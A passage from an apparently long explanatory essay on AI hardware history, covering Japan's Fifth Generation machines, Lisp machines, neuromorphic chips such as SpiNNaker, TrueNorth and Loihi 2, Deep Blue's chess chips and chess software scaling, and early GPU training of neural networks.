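Parallel search also changed the programming language. Prolog, the main logic language, goes back and tries another rule whenever one fails. Keeping track of all the alternatives is difficult when hundreds of processors work on one proof. Kazunori Ueda, a participant whose recollections appear in *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), designed a simpler scheme. Each rule starts with a condition, called a guard. When the guards of several rules hold, the system picks one rule and abandons the others. The project based its parallel language, KL1, on this scheme, which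 made programs easier to run in parallel. But programmers who wanted to search all the alternatives now had to write the search themselves, although automatic search had been one of the main attractions of logic programming for AI.

When MITI committed to the hardware, logic programming existed, but the parallel language for the machines did not, and no one had a working AI program that needed 100 million inferences per second. The organisers did allow time for learning. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, they spent the first three years on basic research with existing machines, the next four on smaller subsystems, and the last four on the prototype. In their preface to the project's final evaluation, Uchida and Fuchi write that the prototype was meant to test the new hardware and software objectively.

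The participating companies built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The biggest machines reportedly passed 100 million inferences per second at their peak, the lower end of the target. The project also produced an operating system and experimental applications, and it released its software for free in 1992. The project did not lead to a commercially successful computer or to anything like human-level AI. At the end, Fuchi said that "ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless", according to the *New York Times*, as quoted by San José State University.

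A two-year follow-on project began in April 1993. Its engineers wrote KLIC, a system that runs KL1 programs on ordinary Unix computers.

### Two explanations of the failure

One explanation, supported by good evidence, is that general-purpose hardware caught up. By 1992, cheaper computers matched or beat Symbolics machines on several Lisp benchmarks, and both Symbolics and the Japanese engineers moved their software to ordinary processors. Weinreb, who had strong reasons to defend the special hardware, wrote that Lisp on conventional machines was "good enough for most purposes".

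Symbolics also made mistakes that had little to do with processors. It signed long leases on offices and a factory it didn't need, and for years it refused to sell its software separately from its expensive machines. But *The Lisp Machine* (P. T. Withington, 1991) refers to the "demise of many Lisp Machine vendors", so one company's bad management cannot be the main reason they failed.

Lisp machines declined because demand for symbolic AI programs fell, as well as because ordinary computers got faster. Demand fell even though a researcher who had needed a $100,000 Lisp machine in 1985 could soon run the same program on a cheap workstation. Weinreb recalls a "huge backlash" against expert systems around 1988, after academics and companies had promised too much. Symbolics wrote a version of Lisp for personal computers and worked with other companies that sold Lisp for them, but by his account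 interest in the language had declined too far. Demand also fell partly because DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, cut its funding in the late 1980s. Its research grants had paid for many of the machines.

This points to the other explanation, that the AI design the machines were built for was not the one that led to broad ability. Expert systems could be valuable. One that ran on Symbolics machines helped American Express staff spot fraudulent card use and earned an estimated return of 45–67% a year. But people had to write its rules, and rules about credit cards don't help a program understand a story or recognise a face. Faster hardware lets a program apply its rules more quickly, but it doesn't add knowledge that nobody has written down.

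Faster computers have since provided a fairly direct test of whether speed was the main obstacle. An ordinary laptop now runs Prolog at tens of millions of inferences per second on one processor core, so a small group of laptops reaches the project's lower target. If speed had been the main obstacle, rule-based programs should have become broadly capable as computers got faster. Instead, neural networks, which learn from examples, gained broad ability. The hardware lottery is also a weak excuse for symbolic AI in this period, because symbolic AI had machines designed for it, unlike most neural network work.

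The test is imperfect because researchers and money moved to other methods, and nobody knows what symbolic AI would have achieved with the same effort. Still, the limits of the AI design explain more than competition from workstations does. Competition explains why customers stopped buying Lisp machines, but only the design's limits explain why cheaper and faster computers did not make the programs succeed.

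### What defenders say was gained

The Lisp machine's defenders can point to its influence on ordinary programming. Weinreb notes that automatic garbage collection became standard in mainstream languages, and he considers Lisp a huge influence on Java and C#. A leading Lisp engineer from Texas Instruments, another maker of Lisp machines, later directed work on the Microsoft system that runs C# programs. These ideas came more from the language and its software than from the special circuits, but the circuits let people use them on large programs before workstations could run Lisp well. The 3600 had 28-bit addresses, so it could reach about 1,000 times as many words of memory as a PDP-10 program, which was limited to 18-bit addresses. Companies also designed products on Lisp machines with a program called ICAD, a use that did not depend on human-level AI.

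In 1984 Fuchi told Creative Computing that the project's purpose was to develop basic technology, and that individual companies could look after short-term benefits. By that standard the project had some success, since it trained a generation of engineers in parallel computing and contributed much to the theory of parallel logic languages. Its need for custom processors to do this is more doubtful. The researchers could have designed KL1 and written many of its programs on ordinary computers, as they did in the first stage, though experiments with hundreds of processors would have been harder to arrange in the 1980s.

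## Brain-like computers built before a working theory of the brain

Some hardware-first projects have copied the brain, the only known example of general intelligence, although nobody knows how it produces intelligence. The engineers who built Japan's parallel inference machines, by contrast, knew how a logic program works. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology popularised the term "neuromorphic" for brain-like machines. Many of their builders hope that researchers will find the missing algorithms once they have hardware that resembles the brain.

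### The case for building the hardware first

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 GPU can use 700. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead estimated that the brain used about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation and a digital chip of the time about 10⁻⁷, a billion times as much. One digital operation took about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. Mead attributed a factor of 100 to the wires, which take far more energy to charge than the transistors they connect, and the other factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in each operation.

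Mead proposed using the physics of the chip to do arithmetic. For example, currents that flow into one wire add up without an adding circuit. Chips that work with continuously varying currents and voltages are analog, whereas digital chips reduce every signal to ones and zeros. Mead's group built an analog "retina" that used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital chip but 100,000 times more than the brain.

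The retina chip, however, performed a computation that the physicist Ernst Mach had already described in 1868. It subtracted the average brightness of the area around each point from the brightness of that point. Nobody has a comparable description of how the brain reasons or plans.

Saving power is also a weak reason to build the hardware early, because a simulation that used a million watts could still show whether an algorithm worked. A better argument is that some algorithms run too slowly on existing machines for anyone to test them properly. An experiment that takes a day on suitable hardware would take almost three years on a computer 1,000 times slower. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) notes that several brain-like learning methods suit analog and neuromorphic hardware but may not be competitive on digital machines. Researchers could therefore pass over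 good methods because they run poorly on the available hardware, a problem known as the hardware lottery.

In *Neuromorphic Chips*, Elton (2016) called neuromorphic chips a plausible path to human-level AI within a few decades. Elton, then a doctoral student in physics, suggested using them to test different theories of how the brain's parts fit together. But he conceded that the brain's overall organisation was largely unknown and nobody could tell how long it would take to find a suitable one.

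### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the more radical suggestion of letting a network learn to use the quirks of one particular analog chip. This would mean giving up a property of digital computing. A digital program gives the same result on every chip of the same type, because the chips are made precisely and run at enough power to keep ones and zeros distinct. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that the learned weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton called this *mortal computation*, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

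Such an analog chip needs a different way to learn. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. That requires an accurate model of how every component responds, but the chip's components all differ slightly. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that these differences make the calculated corrections wrong. It also reports that converting analog signals to digital between layers can take more energy than the analog computation.

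Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, has no backward step. Each layer of the network receives real examples and false ones, and adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. This doesn't require a model of the layer's circuits.

Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston argue in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that AGI may require mortal computation, in which the software can't be separated from the chip it runs on. If so, a team can't finish the software before building the chip. Hinton, however, tested the forward-forward algorithm on ordinary digital computers, using small image-recognition tasks. The simulation couldn't save energy, but it could show whether the network learned.

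Hinton soon became more impressed by digital machines. The abstract of his May 2023 lecture says that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware" (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Identical digital copies of a model can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. A mortal computer can teach another only by having it imitate the first one's outputs, which is slow. Hinton concluded that large digital systems were probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. Mortal computation may still be a good way to save power, but given Hinton's later view, it is a weak reason to delay work on digital AI.

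### The CAM-Brain Machine

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis tried to build an artificial brain without a theory of the brain by letting evolution design it. He started the CAM-Brain project in 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and hoped to reach a billion neurons by 2001. The engineer Michael Korkin and his company Genobyte built the project's machine from 72 FPGAs.

The machine worked with small neural networks, or modules, of about 1,000 neurons each. Each module occupied a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. Every cell was a simple circuit that changed its state based on its neighbours' states, an arrangement known as a cellular automaton (the "CA" in the machine's name). This design suited an FPGA because the cells were identical and needed only short wires.

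To evolve a module, the machine started with a population of random sets of growth instructions. Neurons in the grid followed one set to grow branches and connect to one another. The machine then fed test signals into the finished network and scored how closely its output matched what de Garis wanted. It kept the instructions that scored best, combined and randomly altered them, and grew the next generation. De Garis and Korkin reported that the machine could test tens of thousands of networks in about a second.

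They planned to store up to 65,000 evolved modules in memory, with about 75 million neurons in all, and to have the FPGAs update them fast enough to control a robot kitten, Robokoneko. But evolution designed only the inside of each module. People had to decide what every module should do, devise a test for it and specify how the modules fitted together. At one second per module, the machine could have evolved all 65,000 in 18 hours. If a person needed just one working day to specify each module, specifying them all would have taken about 260 years of work. The FPGAs sped up the evolution, which de Garis knew how to automate, but specifying the modules required a theory of the brain that he didn't have.

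Genobyte delivered a machine to ATR in 1999, but nobody completed the kitten's brain. The published results were mostly single modules for small tasks, such as detecting simple patterns. De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001. Xilinx had also discontinued the line of FPGAs the machine depended on. De Garis later evolved modules with off-the-shelf FPGA boards, and in China he worked with Goertzel on a robot controlled by OpenCog.

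### Spiking neurons and SpiNNaker

Later neuromorphic projects have mostly used spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, called spikes, as brain cells do. In a common version, each neuron has a voltage that rises when a spike arrives and leaks away in between. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike of its own and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, each incoming spike adds 0.4, and the neuron keeps 90% of its voltage from one time step to the next. If a spike arrives at every step, the voltage goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires. If one arrives only every tenth step, the voltage never exceeds 0.62, so the neuron never fires.

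Spikes can save energy because the chip computes only when a spike arrives, which engineers call event-driven computation. If 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, an ordinary neural network uses all 1 million weights at every step. If only 1% of the neurons fire, an event-driven chip needs to look up only 10,000 weights. GPUs gain much less from inactive neurons because they process numbers in large, regular blocks.

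Steve Furber, one of the designers of the original ARM processor, led the development of SpiNNaker, a computer designed to simulate brain circuits in real time, at the University of Manchester. His team first considered building neuron models directly into the hardware. But as Furber explains in Arm's podcast *SpiNNaker 2*, neuroscientists kept changing their models, especially their theories of learning. The team therefore used large numbers of small programmable ARM processors and designed special hardware only for sending spikes between them.

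Christian Mayr of TU Dresden, who led the work on the second SpiNNaker neuromorphic chip, says his group had earlier made the mistake Furber avoided. They tailored several chips closely to particular brain models, and by the time each chip arrived, "the theorists had already moved on". His experience is direct evidence for the software-first view.

A board with 48 of the original SpiNNaker chips simulates hundreds of thousands of neurons on about 27–37 watts, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on less power. But SpiNNaker is useful to neuroscientists. *Constructive community race* (2025) reports that SpiNNaker now regularly runs a standard model of a small piece of cortex in real time, and that this model helped SpiNNaker's designers plan SpiNNaker2.

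The new SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 processors and can simulate more than 150,000 neurons. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, used it to recognise hand gestures from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. A network of 7,859 spiking neurons used 0.74 joules to process one second of input and identified 92% of gestures correctly. The same network identified 94% correctly in ordinary software, but in that test it processed the whole gesture, which lasted six seconds on average.

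The chip also has circuits for the matrix multiplication that ordinary neural networks use. At its most efficient, it performs 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, barely more than the 2.68 trillion that Scholze and colleagues list for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and other devices. They acknowledge that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI.

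Energy measurements for these chips also depend on what the researchers count. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 used 0.3–0.8 millijoules to run a spiking network, orders of magnitude less than a CPU or GPU. But exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as with the other machines. A robot that runs one network continuously could avoid some of that energy use, but a user who keeps loading new networks could lose most of the savings.

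### TrueNorth and LeCun's objection

IBM took a less flexible approach with TrueNorth, a chip it presented in 2014 after years of funding from DARPA. It could simulate a million spiking neurons with 256 million connections using about 70 milliwatts. In the main demonstration, the chip located and labelled people, cyclists and vehicles in video from a fixed camera.

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, objected in a public post that IBM had built the wrong kind of network. LeCun wrote that spiking neurons had never come close to the best accuracy on any task of interest, such as recognising objects in the ImageNet collection of photographs. A spike is either present or absent, while good results on such a task required about 8 bits of precision. A spiking neuron can approximate an 8-bit number by the number of spikes it sends, but this takes up to 255 time steps, or about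 a quarter of a second at TrueNorth's usual step of one millisecond. Codes based on the exact timing of spikes can be faster, but researchers had not shown that they worked as well on hard tasks.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski defended TrueNorth by comparing it to the first transistor, which also needed many generations of improvement. The designers gave their most substantial reply in 2016, when Steven Esser, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues used the chip to run convolutional networks, which LeCun had pioneered. On a standard test with ten categories of small photographs, one chip classified about 1,250 images a second on 0.2 watts and was right 83% of the time. A larger network spread over several chips reached 89%, compared with about 92% for the best conventional network the team cited.

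This result countered, at least for small images, the claim that spiking hardware could not get near good accuracy. But the network and training method came from mainstream AI. The IBM team trained the networks on GPUs with an adapted form of backpropagation, then transferred the weights to TrueNorth. The chip ran a known algorithm using less energy, but it did not lead the team to a new one.

Modha's group then gave up spikes. Its next chip, NorthPole, computes with ordinary numbers of 2 to 16 bits but retains one important feature of the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues ran IBM's 8-billion-weight Granite language model on 84 NorthPole cards. They used 8 bits for the signals between neurons, as LeCun had recommended for image recognition.

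The system averaged 56.8% on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the original model. It served 28 users at once and drew 10 kilowatts, including the servers. Its measured output was 10,341 tokens per second, so it used about one joule per token. DeBole and colleagues don't compare this with a GPU. In 2024 the group reported that, when running a smaller model, NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the fastest-responding GPU in the test. GPUs are least efficient when they have to answer that quickly, because they can't process many requests together. The team trained the 8-billion-weight model for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs to restore the accuracy it lost when they reduced the precision of its numbers.

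### Language models on Loihi 2

Intel has kept event-driven communication in its Loihi chips. Loihi 2, released in 2021, has 120 cores that can each simulate up to 8,192 neurons, and its neurons can send whole numbers as well as simple spikes. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 of the chips to simulate about a billion neurons using up to 2,600 watts. The human brain has about 86 times as many neurons and uses 1/130 of the power, so it has about 11,000 times as many neurons per watt. Biological neurons are also much more complicated than the simulated ones.

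In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on Loihi 2. Apart from a common scale factor, every weight is −1, 0 or +1, so the chip can add, subtract or skip numbers instead of multiplying by each weight. The model uses a running memory of fixed size instead of attention, which processes all the earlier text for each new token, so its energy use per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

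These are the results for texts of 8,000 tokens, with one request at a time:

| Hardware and model | Writing: tokens/s | Writing: mJ/token | Reading: tokens/s | Reading: mJ/token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| H100 GPU, same basic model | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |
| Jetson GPU, Qwen model | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used half as much energy per token as the Jetson and about 1/24 as much as the H100. But an H100 that generates one text at a time is mostly idle, and in a data centre it would usually handle many requests together. When processing input text, the H100 can handle many tokens of the same text at once, and it was almost eight times as fast as Loihi 2 and used less than half the energy. The Loihi figures are preliminary estimates based on measurements of the chip.

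The two small models also differ in quality. On six language tests, the adapted model averaged 39.6% and Qwen, with 500 million weights, averaged 51.1%. Guessing would score about 33% on these multiple-choice tests, so the adapted model beat chance by only about 6 points and Qwen by about 18. Abreu and colleagues suggest that better training would close much of the gap. They tested the adapted model on a GPU, with its numbers rounded as Loihi 2 requires, and found that the rounding did not reduce accuracy. They didn't run it on the Jetson, which lacked the necessary software, so the comparison between the Jetson and Loihi 2 cannot separate the effect of the chip from that of the model.

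In a follow-up, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the model to suit the chip better. During further training, they pushed small signals to exactly zero so that Loihi 2 could skip the associated weights. This eliminated about 80% of the chip's multiply-and-add steps. Average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.7% on a slightly different scoring of the tests.

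Richter and colleagues project that Loihi 2 would then write 224 tokens per second at 75 millijoules each, 5.4 times better than before on both measures. Their headline figure, a speed up to 37 times that of a Jetson, applies to reading a 500-token text, which is too short to keep the Jetson's GPU busy. For 8,000 tokens, their figures imply a speed 6 times that of the Jetson. They calculated all these gains from earlier measurements and have not yet run the new model on Loihi 2.

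### Algorithms that came from the hardware

Neuromorphic hardware has led to some useful technology. Event cameras descend from the silicon retinas of Mead's group. In a 2021 survey of results on the first Loihi chip, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reported that some brain-inspired algorithms were orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than conventional methods. These algorithms addressed problems such as constrained optimisation, robot control and graph search, which OpenCog also needs. But ordinary feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, gained little or nothing from running on Loihi.

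Richter and colleagues' method is perhaps the best example so far of neuromorphic hardware influencing a language model's design. They had a good reason to look for a model with many silent neurons, because Loihi 2 could skip them. But they started from a model that two of them had earlier helped develop on GPUs, and they could train and test the new version without a neuromorphic chip. The chip's known properties guided the research, and a simulator or a written specification might have given them the same guidance.

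None of the algorithms behind today's most capable AI systems came from neuromorphic hardware. Researchers developed backpropagation, convolutional networks and the transformer (the design behind most large language models) on general-purpose machines. Neuromorphic computing has had much less money and far fewer programmers than GPUs, so a good algorithm may still be undiscovered. But researchers have had more than three decades and several large public programmes in which to find one. Furber said in Arm's podcast that neuromorphic computing still lacked a "killer application".

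In the retrospective *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) wrote that neural networks on general-purpose computers had taken "center stage", while brain-like chips had only recently reached the market. Mead still saw a large opportunity in analog chips that run networks already trained on digital hardware, and estimated that they might use 10,000 times less power than digital chips. Engineers have tried this only on a small scale, and noise could build up as signals pass through hundreds of layers. Mead considered training on analog chips much more speculative and thought it would take major inventions.

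## Deep Blue: chess chips for an algorithm already understood

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, contained 480 custom chips that could only play chess. Unlike the neuromorphic engineers, its builders had a method that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had outlined in 1949 and that programmers had tested for decades. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Alex Bernstein, an IBM engineer, wrote the first complete chess program in 1957, and by 1962 an MIT program was playing credible chess while examining 1,100 positions per second. Nobody knew how well the method would play on a much faster machine.

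### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that a chess program of Shannon's type has three parts. A move generator finds the legal moves, an evaluation function scores the positions they lead to, and a search control works back from the scores to the best move. The scores are usually in pawns, so +1 means the computer is about a pawn ahead.

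Suppose the computer can choose between three moves, and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Computer's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | +5 | +2 | 0 |

The computer assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so it plays A, which has the best worst case. This method is called minimax search, and a real program applies it many moves deep.

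Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program first scores the replies to A, which make A worth +1. The first reply to B scores −2, so B can't be worth more than −2, and the program skips the other two replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, so it scores five positions instead of nine.

How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. A program that starts with B, then tries C and A, and always looks at the opponent's weakest replies first has to score all nine positions. When the best moves come first, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu estimates that pruning made the search up to 40 billion times faster, a speedup no chip could have provided.

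### Why chess suited fixed circuits

Deep Blue's move generator was an 8 × 8 grid of small circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent signals along the lines on which it could capture. The circuits then compared the values of the attacked pieces and chose the most valuable as the target. Signals ran back from the target to find the least valuable piece that could take it. The first move generated might therefore be a pawn taking a queen, which is a good move for alpha-beta pruning to try first. Ordinary software would waste time working out every capture just to choose one, but the circuits examined them all at once.

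Evaluation also suited hardware, because a chip can check many features of a position in parallel, such as king safety and the arrangement of the pawns, and add up their weighted scores. Deep Blue's chip processed a position in about 10 clock cycles, while an ordinary processor needed up to 40,000 instructions for the same work. At 24 megahertz, the chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. A 300-megahertz Pentium II executing one instruction per cycle would have searched about 7,500, even though, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*, the Pentium had four times as many transistors as the chess chip.

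PC programs narrowed this gap by doing less work per position. A hardware bug and a slower clock held one early test chip to 7–14% of normal speed, which Hsu says was about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a PC. A chip running at normal speed was therefore only 7 to 14 times as fast as that program. The slowed chip still won all 10 of its games against two leading PC programs. It evaluated positions in much more detail at no cost in speed, whereas each feature added to a PC program's evaluation slows its search. Hsu cautions that the score exaggerates the difference in strength, because the PC programs had serious weaknesses that the chips exploited repeatedly.

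### From Belle to Deep Blue

Belle, a hardwired chess machine from Bell Laboratories, reached the level of a US national master in the early 1980s. Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted Belle's move generator to fit on one chip. He wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times as fast. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the machines that followed:

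| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

Fixed circuits caused trouble even though the algorithm was well known. Deep Thought 2's evaluation hardware couldn't detect bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The team added a software patch, but it slowed the machine and caused errors where software and hardware met. The first Deep Blue chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and corrected ones arrived in January 1996, a month before the first match against Kasparov. Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses during the match and won 4–2.

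The team then designed a new chip with over 8,000 evaluation features, up from about 6,400. Software could adjust the weight of each feature, and the team changed some weights between games in 1997. In a typical 12-ply search (a ply is a move by one player), ordinary processors ran the first eight plies and the chips ran the last four. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the depth, so programmers could still change which lines the machine examined most deeply.

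The Deep Blue team couldn't change the search inside the chips. They had left out null-move pruning, which drops a line of play if one side would still be doing well after skipping a turn, because the early evidence for it seemed too weak. Campbell and colleagues later acknowledged that it might have made Deep Blue significantly better. The chips had a connection for an FPGA that could have added new search methods and features, but the team ran out of time to use it.

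### Stronger play from fewer positions

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in their 1997 match, averaging 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. Hsu predicted in 1999 that a new chess chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion as early as 2000. PC programs soon reached that level without a chess chip. Around 2001 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, analysed the 1997 games on a laptop with the PC program Fritz and was shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

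Elo ratings make such comparisons more exact. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Kasparov was rated about 2,850, and Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance at about 2,875, though six games are too few for a reliable figure.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) measured how well Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, plays when it searches fewer positions. Its rating fell from 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move to 2,977 at 136,500, which was still above Deep Blue's rating. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue searched about 23 billion in a three-minute move, roughly 170,000 times as many as Stockfish did at the lower setting.

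This ratio is only approximate because ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, as Stockfish's developers warn. But even if Stockfish 8 had to reach about 3,270 on Hippke's scale to equal Deep Blue, it would need to search 4.4 million positions per move, and Deep Blue searched about 5,000 times as many. Most of the difference comes from software that wastes less time on bad moves and judges positions better.

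AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with no chess knowledge except the rules. It used a neural network to evaluate positions and choose which moves to explore. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest, a score of 64%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

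AlphaZero used more computation per position and ran on four TPUs, Google's custom chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. The match therefore doesn't separate the effect of software from that of hardware. By 2020, Stockfish's programmers had made up the difference without special chips. They estimated that Stockfish 11 was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost. They later added a small neural network to Stockfish. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) shows that this cut its speed on one machine from about 7.5 to 4.6 million positions per second, but that the slower version gave a better assessment of a position that Stockfish 8 had misjudged against AlphaZero.

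### What a doubling of speed is worth

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, had versions of Belle play each other at different search depths. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra ply added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. It also cites an estimate that searching one more ply requires a machine six times as fast. Six times is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points. Later estimates for strong programs range from almost nothing to about 60 points per doubling.

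Hippke's measurements show why the estimates vary so much. Increasing Stockfish 8's search 128-fold, from 4,300 positions per move to about 546,000, raised its rating by 1,194 points. The same 128-fold increase starting from 136,500 positions, to 17.5 million, added only 325 points, and the last doubling added 14. A special chip therefore helps most when a program has very little computing power. Hippke tested Stockfish against slowed versions of itself, which tends to exaggerate rating differences, but Thompson's results also show falling returns.

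Since a faster machine and a better program both raise the rating, chess offers an exchange rate between them. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The result converts into a hardware speedup as follows:

1. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, so eight years of better software were worth a 32-fold hardware speedup.
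2. That is five doublings, or one every 19 months.
3. Good PC processors costing under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast over the same period. That is three doublings, or one every 32 months.
4. Together, software and hardware gave a PC owner the equivalent of a machine 256 times as fast (32 × 8).

At that rate, someone who kept Stockfish 3 and waited for faster PCs would have needed about 13 years to get the improvement that programmers achieved in eight. Hippke used fast games of 30 seconds or less, so the ratio may differ at tournament speed. On an independent rating list, faster PCs accounted for about half of the 379-point gap between the two versions. Grace had earlier examined four decades in which chess programs gained about 50 points a year, and the noisy evidence was consistent with hardware also providing half of that gain.

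The gains have continued. According to its release notes, Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least 6 times as fast as version 14 with roughly the same quality. In 2026 the developers reported gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 and up to another 44 for Stockfish 19.

### Could a 1990s PC have beaten Kasparov?

Hippke calls it a *hardware overhang* when computers are already fast enough for a task but the algorithms aren't good enough. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994, and a year later revised the date to 1997. Actual PC programs reached that level only around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years.

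Even the revised date may be too late. By Hippke's figures, a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions per second, so it could search 136,500 positions in 22 seconds, while tournament rules allowed about three minutes per move. But old PCs had little memory, and Hippke had to recompile the program for their older instruction sets, so the estimate could be off by several years.

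It's also doubtful that anyone in the 1990s could have written Stockfish 8. Its developers test proposed changes in thousands of games. In the year before Stockfish 11, one volunteer connected a data centre to the testing system, which at its peak used 17,466 processor cores to play 25,600 games a minute. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs just to generate games. Much of what counts as software progress in chess therefore depended on fast hardware for research, though that hardware was not built for chess.

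Christiano (2021) noted in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that programmers write each new program for the machines of its day, so a test on a modern PC measures how well the program suits modern PCs as well as how good its ideas are. He proposed also running new programs on old hardware. Hippke's tests with Stockfish 8 do roughly that and still show a large gain from software.

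### Why chess is an easy case

Chess has fixed rules, so a move generator never goes out of date. Every game ends in a win, draw or loss, so a few thousand games can show whether a change to the program helped. Deep Blue's designers also knew decades in advance what the machine had to compute. They were least certain how much each feature was worth, and they could leave that to adjustable weights.

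One commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is far from typical of AI, because a problem has a long, smooth record of progress only if no breakthrough has suddenly solved it. The exchange rate in chess may therefore not apply to language models, for which researchers have made separate estimates.

Even Go lacked one of these advantages. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody found rules of thumb that could evaluate a Go position well, so programs had to learn to do this from games. An engineer in 1997 could have put Go's rules into a circuit, but not a good evaluation function. Hsu thought Deep Blue's methods might work for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but that Go might remain out of reach for some time. AlphaZero later learned all three games with the same algorithm and network design.

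## From graphics chips to Google's TPU

Google began work on the first TPU (tensor processing unit), a forerunner of the chips that ran AlphaZero, in 2013. By then, neural networks had already worked well on ordinary processors and on graphics chips made for video games.

### From 16,000 cores to 12 graphics chips

In 2012 Google attracted wide attention with a neural network that learned to detect cats and human faces from unlabeled images. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), by Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues, describes how the network was trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Le, Ng and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, partly because slow training forced researchers to keep networks and datasets small.

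A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reproduced the result in a couple of days on three servers. Each server had four GTX 680 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to gamers. One neuron in the network told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing.

The first program ran at less than a third of the GPU's top speed, because each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image and most entries in the table of weights were therefore zero. Coates and colleagues then adapted the AI design to the hardware they could buy, changing the network slightly so that whole blocks of neurons took input from the same patch. Each block became an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main operations ran two to three times as fast.

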